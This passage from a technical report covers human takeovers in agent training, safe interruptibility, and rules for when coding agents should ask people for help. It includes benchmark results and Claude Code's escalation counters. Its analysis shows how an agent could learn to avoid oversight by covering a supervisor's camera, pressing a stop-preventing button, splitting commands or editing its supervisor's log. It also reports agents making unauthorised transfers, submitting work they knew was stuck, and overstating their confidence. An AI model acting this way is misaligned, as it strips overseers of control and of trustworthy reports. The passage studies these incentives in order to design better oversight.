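2. The moment at which a person takes over therefore carries information about the agent's actions, even if the person then acts badly.
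3. An agent that learns to avoid takeovers will, as a result, learn to do the task.

The paper's example is a safety driver in a self-driving car who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, whereas a car that tries to avoid the takeover can learn to slow down earlier. The first premise is plausible, and the paper's bounds depend on it. With DAgger, the guaranteed performance depends on how well the expert acts. With RLIF, it depends on whichever is better, the policy the expert acts on or the one the expert uses to judge the agent. Someone who drives badly but judges driving well can therefore teach more through RLIF than through DAgger.

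The experiments were simulations with programs as experts, some of them very poor. The program took over either at random or when its value estimates showed that the agent was about to choose badly. In the table, 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers timed by value | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
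| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

With well-timed takeovers, the agents far surpassed their teachers. With random timing, two of the three did worse than agents that had only cloned demonstrations. The scores for random timing varied widely between runs, but the method clearly depends heavily on when the takeovers happen. It also worked with a real robot arm and a human operator. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes, succeeding 100 percent of the time, and to unfold a cloth with 95 percent success.

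Evidence from more people is less favourable. The simulated experts took over because of the agent's current action, but *Q-OIL*'s participants mostly reacted to a lack of progress. In recordings set aside for testing, a model based on the current action was right 11 percent of the time when it predicted a takeover, compared with 8 percent for random guesses. A model based on recent progress was right 17.5 percent of the time, but still left most of the timing unexplained.

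Four people then supervised agents on two simulated tasks, for 8,000 steps on one and 12,000 on the other. The RLIF agents failed to learn in that time. An agent can still learn to link a late penalty to the real mistake, as in *TORL-VLA*, so they might have succeeded with more practice. But practice on real robots is usually limited, and an agent whose only reward is a penalty also gets no direct signal when it finishes the task.

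### The case for indifference

The third premise fails if the agent can avoid takeovers without doing the task better. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment in which the agent might be stopped on the way to its goal, but can make a detour to press a button that prevents this. An agent that loses its reward when someone stops it has a reason to press the button.

People also stop agents for reasons unrelated to the agents' behaviour, such as maintenance or an upgrade. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong therefore proposed safe interruptibility, the requirement that an agent learn neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. During an interruption, someone else's policy temporarily chooses the agent's actions, which this report calls a takeover. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition,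 in which a parameter θₜ, between 0 and 1, controls how fully the agent responds to interruptions at step t. It starts low enough for the agent to gain experience of its own and approaches 1 over time. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns under these conditions becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

Whether a learner meets the requirement depends on how it estimates the future. Q-learning, which the Tower of Hanoi agent used, updates its estimate for an action towards

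r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions available in the next state. A related method called Sarsa updates towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that actually follows.

Suppose a delivery robot can use a corridor where, half the time, supervisors take over and turn it round because cleaners are at work. From inside the corridor, carrying on is worth 10 and turning round is worth 2. A detour around the corridor is worth 8. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10, the value of the best action there, regardless of who chooses the action. Sarsa averages over the actions taken and gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so its robot learns to take the detour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that methods like Sarsa can sometimes meet the requirement after a simple change. Here, the robot could update towards the action its own policy would have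 chosen in the corridor, instead of the one the supervisor chose.

An agent that is indifferent to takeovers can end up with less reward. The Q-learning robot keeps entering a corridor that brings it only 6 on average, when the detour would bring 8. If the supervisors will always be there, taking the detour is better planning. Requiring indifference makes sense when takeovers are temporary, or when an agent that learns to avoid them would be worse than an inefficient one.

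Using Q-learning is also not enough to stop the agent learning to avoid takeovers. The result applies when the supervisor replaces the agent's action with another and the learner records the replacement. If the supervisor instead holds the agent in place until time runs out, the learner records an action that led nowhere, and the agent learns to avoid that spot like any other dead end. The robot must also be allowed to continue in the corridor often enough to learn that doing so is worth 10. And if the designers deduct 1 for each takeover, as RLIF does deliberately, the penalty becomes part of r, so even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid takeovers.

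Safe interruptibility doesn't solve the credit problem either. Q-learning values the state in which a cup is jammed by the best known action from that state, which may be the supervisor's rescue. That estimate is fair once the robot can copy the rescue, but too high until then.

Most of the language-model results on hints use GRPO, a policy gradient method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups policy gradient methods with Sarsa. If a supervisor stops some of a model's attempts and they score 0, GRPO makes everything in those attempts less likely, whether or not the stop was justified. If other attempts escape notice and pass, GRPO reinforces whatever helped them escape notice. The choice of what to score therefore matters even more for language models than for a robot trained with Q-learning.

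### A mistaken supervisor and a covered camera

Two changes to the cup example test the arguments for and against a penalty. First, suppose the supervisor also takes over by mistake in half of the attempts that would have succeeded. Second, suppose the robot can cover the supervisor's camera with its arm. This reduces its reward by 0.02 and prevents all takeovers, but doesn't help it succeed with the cup. The table shows the value of aligning first in each case.

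| How the learner treats a takeover | In view, accurate supervisor | In view, mistaken supervisor | Camera covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the rescued success in full | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Cuts off credit | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Cuts off credit and charges 1 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.63 |
| Counts only the penalty, as RLIF does | −0.30 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Ignores takeovers, as safe interruptibility requires | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

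The learner in the first row seeks takeovers because it benefits from being rescued. It therefore has no reason to cover the camera, and it prefers to push at once and let the supervisor sort out the jam.

Cutting off credit works well when the supervisor is accurate. The robot aligns the cup and leaves the camera alone, because any attempt the supervisor takes over would have failed anyway. With the mistaken supervisor, each false alarm takes away a success, and covering the camera becomes worth 0.33. Cutting off credit can therefore give the robot a reason to prevent takeovers, even without a penalty for them.

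Penalising the robot for takeovers makes covering the camera worthwhile with either supervisor. RLIF's rule gives the robot the same reason to cover the camera. Once it has done so, it has no reason to align the cup, because pushing also scores 0. A designer could give it a reason to do the task well by adding the task reward back, as *TORL-VLA* does, but the robot would still gain by covering the camera.

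False alarms do less damage to the choice between the two actions. Even when the supervisor interrupts half of the good attempts of both kinds, aligning still scores above pushing under both the second rule (0.30 against 0.10) and the third (−0.35 against −0.80). The order reverses only when the supervisor wrongly interrupts more than 90 percent of the good attempts. But if the supervisor made most of the mistakes on one kind of action, for example by always interrupting an unfamiliar but correct grasp, the agent would learn to avoid that grasp.

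A designer would want the values in the last row, but they are hard to obtain. The robot can learn them only if the supervisor sometimes lets it continue when they would normally take over. That risks little harm with a plastic cup, but the harm may be too great with an egg or a live database.

A robot arm on a bench has few ways to hide what it does, so the penalty in *TORL-VLA* carries little of this risk. A coding agent may be able to change its own permissions, split a command into harmless-looking parts or write to the log that its supervisor reads. The Atari agent received a penalty for each block but still found and exploited a gap in its Blocker.

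It seems safer to penalise coding agents for the harm they do than for human takeovers. A training environment can check whether the database tables still exist at the end and subtract reward if they don't, whether or not anyone stepped in. The agent then loses no reward when someone takes over for maintenance, and it gains nothing by hiding a deletion, provided it can't tamper with the check. Penalising takeovers is still useful where no such check exists, as long as people review which takeovers were justified before the agent trains on the data.

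### How much help the agent needs, and from whom

HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system published in 2025, combines reinforcement learning with human takeovers and stores the corrections as part of the agent's experience. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The trained policies succeeded 83.7 percent of the time, but people had controlled 54 percent of the training steps overall and 77 percent for towel folding.

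*UniIntervene++* automates most of that work. At each decision point, a program gives control to one of three candidates. The first is the learning policy. The second, trajectory correction, steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration. The third, CodePolicy, carries out a plan built from ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper, moving to an object and closing it. The program learns from the results which candidate to choose, and receives a small penalty each time it chooses trajectory correction or CodePolicy.

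Such a program might otherwise keep relying on help that worked early on and fail to detect that the policy has improved, so it reserves periods in which the policy must act without automated help. These periods get longer after several successful ones in a row and shorter after a safety problem. Regular tests of what the agent can do alone thus set the pace at which the help is faded.

| System | Success after training (%) | Training steps under human control (%) |
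|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| AutoSERL | 73.7 | 14.3 |
| UniIntervene | 83.7 | 18.8 |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7 | 0.8 |

AutoSERL and UniIntervene are earlier attempts at automation, and their recovery methods don't adapt as the agent learns. UniIntervene++ had 18 more successes in 300 test episodes than the next best method, a 6-point lead.

Counting automated help, the agent was assisted in 56 percent of training steps, slightly more than with HIL-SERL, even though the human share was only 0.8 percent. Programs took over work from the person at the controls, but someone had to prepare them, along with the demonstrations and object recognition they rely on. That preparation is worthwhile for a task that a company will train many times, but may not be for a single job.

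The agent received less help as it improved. On a ring-moving task, the policy was in control 36 percent of the time at the start of training and 91 percent at the end, while its success rate without help rose from 0 to 88 percent. *EXPO-FT* (2026) reports the same pattern with a human supervisor, who intervened often at first and not at all by the end.

A falling number of takeovers is weak evidence of learning on its own. The supervisor may have become tired or more trusting, and an agent trained with a penalty may have found another way to avoid takeovers. The number of takeovers can also fall faster than the supervisor's workload. When a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, training with *Q-OIL* involved 17 takeovers, compared with 36 for a similar method that gave no bonus. The share of steps under human control was 18 percent, compared with 25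 percent for the other method, so each takeover lasted longer on average. The convincing evidence came from a test without a supervisor, in which the robot completed the task in 50 percent of episodes with *Q-OIL* and in none with the other method.

Lin and colleagues also provide a rough comparison between small corrections and fuller control, although programs gave both kinds of help. Trajectory correction only adjusts where the arm is going, while CodePolicy takes over a whole stretch of the task.

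| Help available in training | Success at moving the ring (%) | Success at folding the towel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Trajectory correction only | 0 | 0 |
| CodePolicy only | 50 | 47 |
| Both, chosen at random with fixed odds | 75 | 80 |
| Both, chosen by the learned program | 88 | 85 |

With small corrections but no CodePolicy, the agent hardly ever reached a success to learn from, so it learned nothing it could use. The students in Frozen Lake that had only hard resets had much the same problem. One recorded failure of AutoSERL, which also guides the arm back to a demonstrated path, suggests why small corrections were not enough. The gripper had closed without the ring in it, and the correction returned the arm to the right path, so the empty gripper moved to the target. CodePolicy could open the gripper and try again.

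But full control alone did much worse than the combination. When the arm has the right plan but is slightly off course, a small correction leaves it in a situation its own actions produced, and the agent can practise from there. These results don't settle how a person should divide their effort between nudging and taking over, because a person's nudge can contain more judgement than a return to a recorded path. They do suggest matching the correction to the fault. If a coding agent has the right migration plan but the wrong database address, the supervisor only needs to correct the address. If the agent has also misunderstood which tables the migration should touch, correcting the address would let it carry out the wrong plan, so the supervisor has to take over the planning as well.

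## Where to set the threshold for asking a human

A programmer can correct an address or take over the planning only while watching the agent. Much of the time nobody is watching, so the agent or its automated checker has to decide whether to go ahead or ask a person. In the simplest case, there is one action to consider and one question to ask.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and the delay. Assume for now that a correct action costs nothing and that the person always gives the right answer. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and asking costs c. Asking is cheaper when c < (1 − p)L, which means when

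p < 1 − c/L

Suppose a question takes two minutes of a programmer's time. If the agent is about to overwrite a configuration file, and a mistake would take 50 minutes to repair, the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. If it is naming a new column, and a bad name would take 4 minutes to fix, the threshold is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. An agent that is 90 percent sure should therefore ask about the file but name the column itself. Acting without asking would lose 5 minutes on average for the file and 0.4 minutes for the column. If a mistake takes no more time to fix than the question takes, asking is never worthwhile.

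*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces the rule to Chow, who in 1957 studied the trade-off between how many errors a classifier makes and how many inputs it rejects instead of guessing. Later work on "learning to defer" also took into account the accuracy of the expert who receives the rejected cases.

The two possible answers to a question can need different confidence thresholds. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes this point about an environmental warning system, where wrongly predicting a safe day is the worse error. Similarly, a coding agent should be far surer before it concludes that a database is the test copy than before it concludes that it is the live one. Mistaking the live database for the test copy can destroy customer records, while the opposite mistake wastes a few minutes.

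### When the person can be wrong too

If the person is right with probability q, asking costs c + (1 − q)L. The threshold becomes

q − c/L

With q = 0.9, the threshold for the configuration file falls from 0.96 to 0.86. An agent that is 88 percent likely to be right should now act alone, because acting loses 6 minutes on average and asking loses 7.

The right value of q is the person's accuracy on the cases the agent hands over, which may be harder than average. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives an example where the helper was a larger model instead of a person. A small coding model solved 62.3 percent of 257 programming tasks, and the larger one solved 80.9 percent. But the larger model solved only 55.7 percent of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so setting q to 0.81 would have overestimated the help. *READY or Not* (2026) makes a related objection to judging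 a system by how often it defers to people, since that rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. q can also fall during the day, because reviewers become less reliable when requests pile up.

### Unfinished work and the option to wait

Shaikh's main subject is an agent that is partway through a task and can hand the rest to a stronger model. Continuing costs something even if the agent turns out to be right. If r is the cost of finishing the task, the agent should hand over when

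p < q − c/L + r/L

With c = 2, L = 50, q = 0.95 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.93 instead of 0.91. This extra term applies only if the helper's cost c includes doing the rest of the job. If a programmer answers a question and the agent then carries on, r is the same whether or not the agent asks, so the term cancels out.

The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone, but leaves out the option of working a little longer and deciding with better evidence. Shaikh calculated the value of waiting by working backwards from the last step, then tested both rules in a simulation of 40-step tasks. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each step. The agent alone was right 60 percent of the time and the helper 90 percent.

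| Rule | Tasks handed over (%) | Correct final answers (%) | Average cost, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 60.1 | 0.479 |
| Always hand over | 100 | 90.1 | 0.249 |
| Apply the formula at every step | 68 | 93.4 | 0.195 |
| Include the value of waiting | 40 | 96.0 | 0.151 |

At the first step the formula's threshold was 0.828, so the agent handed over most tasks before it had learned much about them. When the calculation included the value of waiting, the threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75. The agent should therefore keep working unless it is almost certain to fail, then apply the ordinary formula before it gives an answer. When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the best rule was to hand over immediately throughout the first half of the task. The final accuracies above 90.1 percent deserve little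 weight, because the simulated helper did equally well on easy and hard tasks.

Waiting to ask a human is worthwhile only while the agent's intermediate steps use few resources and do no harm. For a coding agent, this usually means until it proposes a command that changes something.

In the trial with the two coding models, a program estimated the small model's chance of success from how uncertain that model was about each word of its output. When the estimate fell below 50 percent, the program handed the task to the larger model. This raised accuracy from 62.3 to 74.7 percent, with handovers coming on average 29 percent of the way through. The models together generated about as much text as the small model did alone, although text from a larger model costs more to produce. Early estimates were barely better than chance. The program rated a random success above a random failure 51 percent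 of the time at the start and 76 percent by the end. The trial used one fixed threshold, so it didn't test the schedule from the simulation, and nobody has shown that the savings carry over when the helper is a person.

### Adding what the agent learns

None of these formulas counts the effect of today's decision on later work. The following term is this report's own extension. Let D be the value of what comes out of acting, in lessons for later tasks, minus the value of what comes out of asking. The full rule is then to ask when

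p < q − (c − r + D)/L

A positive D lowers the threshold, so the agent asks less. A negative D raises it. With a person who is always right, a question that costs 2 and no remaining work, a difference of one minute has this effect:

| Learning value D | Threshold when an error costs 4 | Threshold when an error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (acting teaches more) | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
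| −1 (asking teaches more) | 0.75 | 0.98 |

D is likely to be positive for an agent in training that works on a disposable copy and succeeds some of the time, because it learns from a mix of successes and failures. If the agent fails every attempt, a hint or demonstration teaches it more than another failure would, and D is negative.

A deployed agent's weights stay fixed, so D depends mostly on what someone writes down. If a programmer answers a question with "every address ending in -prod is live" and that answer goes into the agent's notes, it can replace many later questions. A bare "yes, go ahead" teaches the agent almost nothing, so D is close to zero. Asking can also be the better way for supervisors to find out how good the agent is. If the agent states what it intends to do before the person answers, supervisors can tell from the record whether it would have been right, while an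 unchecked action may leave no such record.

Nobody has measured D for a working agent, so any figure would be a rough guess. The guess matters least where errors do the most harm, because the formula divides D by L. A learning benefit worth a few minutes can justify letting an agent choose its own column names, but not letting it experiment on the live database.

### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

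If losing the customer records would do as much harm as losing 100,000 minutes of work, a two-minute question is worth asking unless the agent is at least 99.998 percent likely to be right. That means being wrong no more than once in 50,000 database deletions. No team has enough records of such deletions to check this, so it makes sense to skip the estimate and always ask.

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, combine both approaches in a proposed standard for how agents contact people. The agent asks when its confidence in the next action is below a set threshold, and always asks before actions marked as critical, such as deleting a database or transferring money. It also asks for help when it is stuck in a loop. In a simulated example, an agent repairing an online shop's checkout service couldn't tell which of two configuration files was in use. Its confidence was below 0.8, so it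 asked an engineer. It asked again before restarting the live service, because restarts were marked as critical. A threshold of 0.8 is right only if an error is five times as bad as a question, so using it for every ordinary action assumes that errors in all of them are equally bad. Liang and colleagues demonstrated the procedure only in this example and did not measure how often it prevents harm.

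Permission is another reason for fixed rules. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and still do damage by taking a sensible-looking step that the user never authorised. An agent may be 99 percent sure that deleting an old branch will fix the build, and be right, but the branch may belong to a colleague. The coding agent's instructions in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) therefore require it to get confirmation before deleting files or branches, dropping database tables, overwriting shared history or sending messages. They add that approving an action once does not approve it in other contexts.

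Agents also don't seem to become more careful on their own when an action has lasting effects. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks they should have refused or queried. The models held back correctly on 58.5 percent of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8 percent of tasks that only involved getting information. In the simulated environments, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 they should not have sent. The transfers failed only because the account lacked the funds, though a deliberate spending limit would also have stopped them.

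The software that carries out an agent's action often doesn't ask for confirmation first. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Among tools that can do things like irreversibly delete data or move money, an estimated 90 percent have no confirmation step on the server that runs them (95 percent confidence interval 82 to 95). For those tools, protection depends on the agent's own software.

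Fixed rules can require approval for safe actions and let risky ones through without it. Suppose an agent deletes 50 temporary tables a day from a disposable copy, is right 99 percent of the time, and each mistake takes 4 minutes to fix. Letting it act takes up an average of 2 minutes a day, while asking a human about each table, at 2 minutes per question, takes up 100. A spending limit of $100 stops a $101 payment to a regular supplier but allows a $99 payment to a stranger.

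Rules also miss harmful actions that nobody listed. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule against permanent deletion that names dozens of ways to delete things, from database records to cloud storage. Such a rule could still miss a command like the Prisma one that compared two database structures and emptied 22 live tables as a side effect.

It is often better to reduce the damage an error can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether any account available to the agent can delete both the data and its backups, and separating those powers before adjusting prompts or filters. If a safe backup reduces the time lost to a wrong deletion from 100,000 minutes to 50, the threshold drops from 0.99998 to 0.96, a level a team could at least test.

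### The thresholds that language models already use

An agent that can ask for help has a threshold in practice, even if nobody set one. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this threshold for eight language models. Using records of real human decisions, they had the models predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth set of records, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, served as an additional check.

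1. The model read a case, along with a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. For example, lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700.
2. The model made its prediction.
3. It then saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

The researchers repeated this for 250 cases in each condition. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate against accuracy, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 percent as the model's implicit threshold. The last column below shows the cost ratio at which each threshold would be correct, calculated by reversing the basic rule.

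| Model | Implicit threshold (%) | Cost of an error for which this is right, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100 | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100 | None |

A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer questions and more errors without changing any instructions. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The exact thresholds are less certain than the spread between models, because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, and a threshold above 100 percent only means that the fitted line never reached 50 percent. In the self-driving cases, the six models tested escalated between 68 and 100 percent of the time, and the accuracy note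 made little difference.

None of these thresholds was wrong, because the researchers hadn't yet told the models how bad an error was compared with escalating. They then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75 percent the right threshold. The table shows how often each model made the correct choice between acting and asking after being told this.

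| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs only | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning only | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen unless it also reasoned before answering. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 cases each, so small differences there could be due to chance.

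Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on written examples that took the accuracy from the note, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. It then chose correctly almost every time, both at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film ratings, which had not been part of its training. Without the accuracy note, the share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent, and to between 48 and 68 percent at a cost ratio of 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy and made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent.

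### Whether agents ask at the right time

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed or made unclear. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent could send questions to a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about these gaps. The agent could spot most gaps only after starting work.

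The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information (%) | Database tasks, must ask (%) | Programming tasks, full information (%) | Programming tasks, must ask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

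These drops are larger than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent could hardly ever pass without asking, and missing one gap was enough to fail. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the gaps. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find every gap in a task with four of them in only 14 percent of attempts. Asking about so few gaps is still a serious weakness. On programming tasks, the models asked about only 24 to 36 percent of them, and about half of their questions were irrelevant or repeated.

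In 45 percent of one class of failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway instead of asking a human. Raising or lowering the threshold for asking wouldn't have fixed this, because Claude wasn't acting on its own doubts.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected score when the question has more than a one in four chance of being about a real gap, so the reward implies a threshold for asking. The model learned to find more gaps with fewer wasted questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

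*AgentAbstain* tests both kinds of mistake with pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, which means that the agent should carry out one and refuse or query the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4 percent. On average, the 17 models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 percent of those they should have refused or queried.

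When the problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Greater ability doesn't guarantee better judgement about when to ask. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

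### When the agent is confidently wrong

The formula requires the true p, but the p an agent reports is often too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time.

Overconfidence does harm when it lifts an agent's estimate above the threshold for asking. An agent might have a 22 percent chance of being right but believe it has a 77 percent chance. If an error wastes 50 minutes and a question takes 2, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 96 percent, so it still asks. If an error wastes 4 minutes, the threshold is 50 percent, so the agent acts and loses an expected 3.1 minutes instead of the 2 a question would take. The loss is much larger when an error wastes 50 minutes and the agent reports 97 percent confidence with the same 22 percent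 chance of being right, because it then acts without asking and loses an expected 39 minutes.

In Shaikh's simulation, confident errors also reduced the number of requests, so a team that watched only that number might have thought the agent was improving. When 30 percent of the tasks that were going to fail gave the same signals as successful ones, the share of tasks handed over fell from 47 to 37 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 95.2 to 85.7 percent.

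If an agent always overestimates its accuracy by the same amount, the supervisor can raise the threshold by that amount. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that a fixed correction is rarely enough. They estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the note. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with estimated confidence of 80 percent and actual accuracy of 78 percent, but its confidence was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

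A better remedy is to recalibrate for each kind of task. The team collects past actions with known outcomes, groups them by the confidence the agent reported, and uses each group's actual success rate as p. If the agent was right in 80 of 100 migrations where it claimed 95 percent confidence, the team uses 0.80 as p when it claims 95 percent for another migration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' reported confidence was too high to use as a probability without such a correction, but was still useful for ranking cases. A team with time to answer ten questions a day could use the ranking to choose them, provided the possible errors would be about equally harmful.

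Recalibration can't separate the 20 wrong migrations from the 80 right ones, because the agent reported the same confidence for all of them. With a threshold of 96 percent, the recalibrated agent would have to ask about all 100. To ask less often safely, it needs new evidence, such as a check of which database the address leads to. Calibration also depends on how the team asks for the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated answers when they told the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of asking how likely it was to succeed.

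### When nobody knows the cost of an error

*UtilityBench* (2026) notes that an existing measure for systems that can decline to answer takes the cost of each error as given and doesn't explain how to estimate it. A supervisor often doesn't need an exact figure. Solving the basic rule for L shows that acting is right only if

L < c/(1 − p)

If an agent is 95 percent likely to be right and asking a question takes 2 minutes, the limit is 40 minutes. The supervisor then only has to judge whether a mistake would waste more time than that.

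If the time lost to a bad command varies, the threshold should depend on the average loss, and rare disasters can account for most of that average. Suppose a bad command usually wastes 4 minutes but one time in ten wastes 400. The average is 43.6 minutes and the threshold is 0.954. Using the usual 4 minutes instead would put the threshold at 0.5.

Organisations can instead choose a maximum error rate, as in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), which uses test data to find a confidence level that keeps errors among unassisted answers below a stated limit. This suits a hospital or bank that has to defend a standard but can't put a number on the harm from each mistake. Even so, tolerating a 4 percent chance of error on an action implicitly treats an error as 25 times as bad as asking a question.

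A limit on average risk also permits individual actions that the basic rule would not. If 90 actions each have a 1 percent risk of error and 10 have a 31 percent risk, the average is 4 percent. If each error loses 50 minutes, the ten riskier actions lose an average of 15.5 minutes each, so under the basic rule the agent should ask about all ten.

### When small errors add up

Suppose each mistake takes 4 minutes to fix and asking a human takes 2 minutes. An agent with a 5 percent chance of being wrong on each decision stays below the 50 percent threshold, so it never asks. Over 100 decisions it makes about five mistakes, which take 20 minutes to fix, while asking every time would take 200 minutes. The rule for a single decision is still right over many decisions, even if the total looks bad, as long as the mistakes are separate and the time to fix them adds up.

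Judging each decision separately goes wrong when the same doubt affects many of them. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether dates in a table are in local time, and it will write 20 scripts that depend on the answer. One wrong guess spoils all 20, at 4 minutes each, so L is 80 minutes and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.975. An agent that is 95 percent confident should therefore ask before it writes the first script. If it judges each script separately, it will use the 0.5 threshold and wrongly decide 20 times not to ask.

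Small risks also add up when every step has to be right. A migration of 100 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of success, has only a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error. If one uncorrected error makes the result useless, an error at any step should be counted as losing the whole migration, not as the minute it would take to repair that step. The loss is smaller if a test at the end reliably finds the faulty step.

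Fixed rules have the same weakness if they apply to each action separately. An agent with a $100 limit per payment can make 50 payments of $99 without asking anyone, so the total also needs a limit.

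## Escalation rules over a whole session

A limit on total spending catches the fifty small payments because it adds them up across decisions. A supervisor can track refusals the same way. One blocked command is weak evidence that a person should step in, since either the agent or the checker may have made the mistake. The agent's next actions, and how soon the checker has to block it again, are better evidence.

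### Claude Code's rule

As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation for auto mode describes the following sequence:

1. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which allow or forbid particular commands or require a question. Reading files and editing most files in the working folder need no further check. Nearly everything else goes to the automated checker.
2. If the checker blocks an action, the action doesn't run, and the agent receives a reason and keeps working. It can look for a safer route or ask the user. The user gets a notification and can approve the action for another try.
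3. Claude Code counts the blocks in a row and the blocks in the whole session. When the first count reaches 3 or the second reaches 20, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again.
4. When the user approves the action in question, auto mode resumes.

Users can't change either number. Any allowed action resets the first count to zero, according to the September version of the same page, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The second count lasts for the session and resets only when it reaches its own limit.

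Some runs have no user to ask, for example when a script starts the agent overnight. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such a run once it reached either limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Three false alarms therefore no longer end an overnight run, but an agent can now keep trying something forbidden until the run ends.

Claude Code has a separate rule for deleting critical folders, such as the user's home directory. In a terminal session in auto mode, it asks the user and waits two minutes for a response. If none comes, it refuses the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered requests, it stops asking and refuses such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

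### What the counters detect

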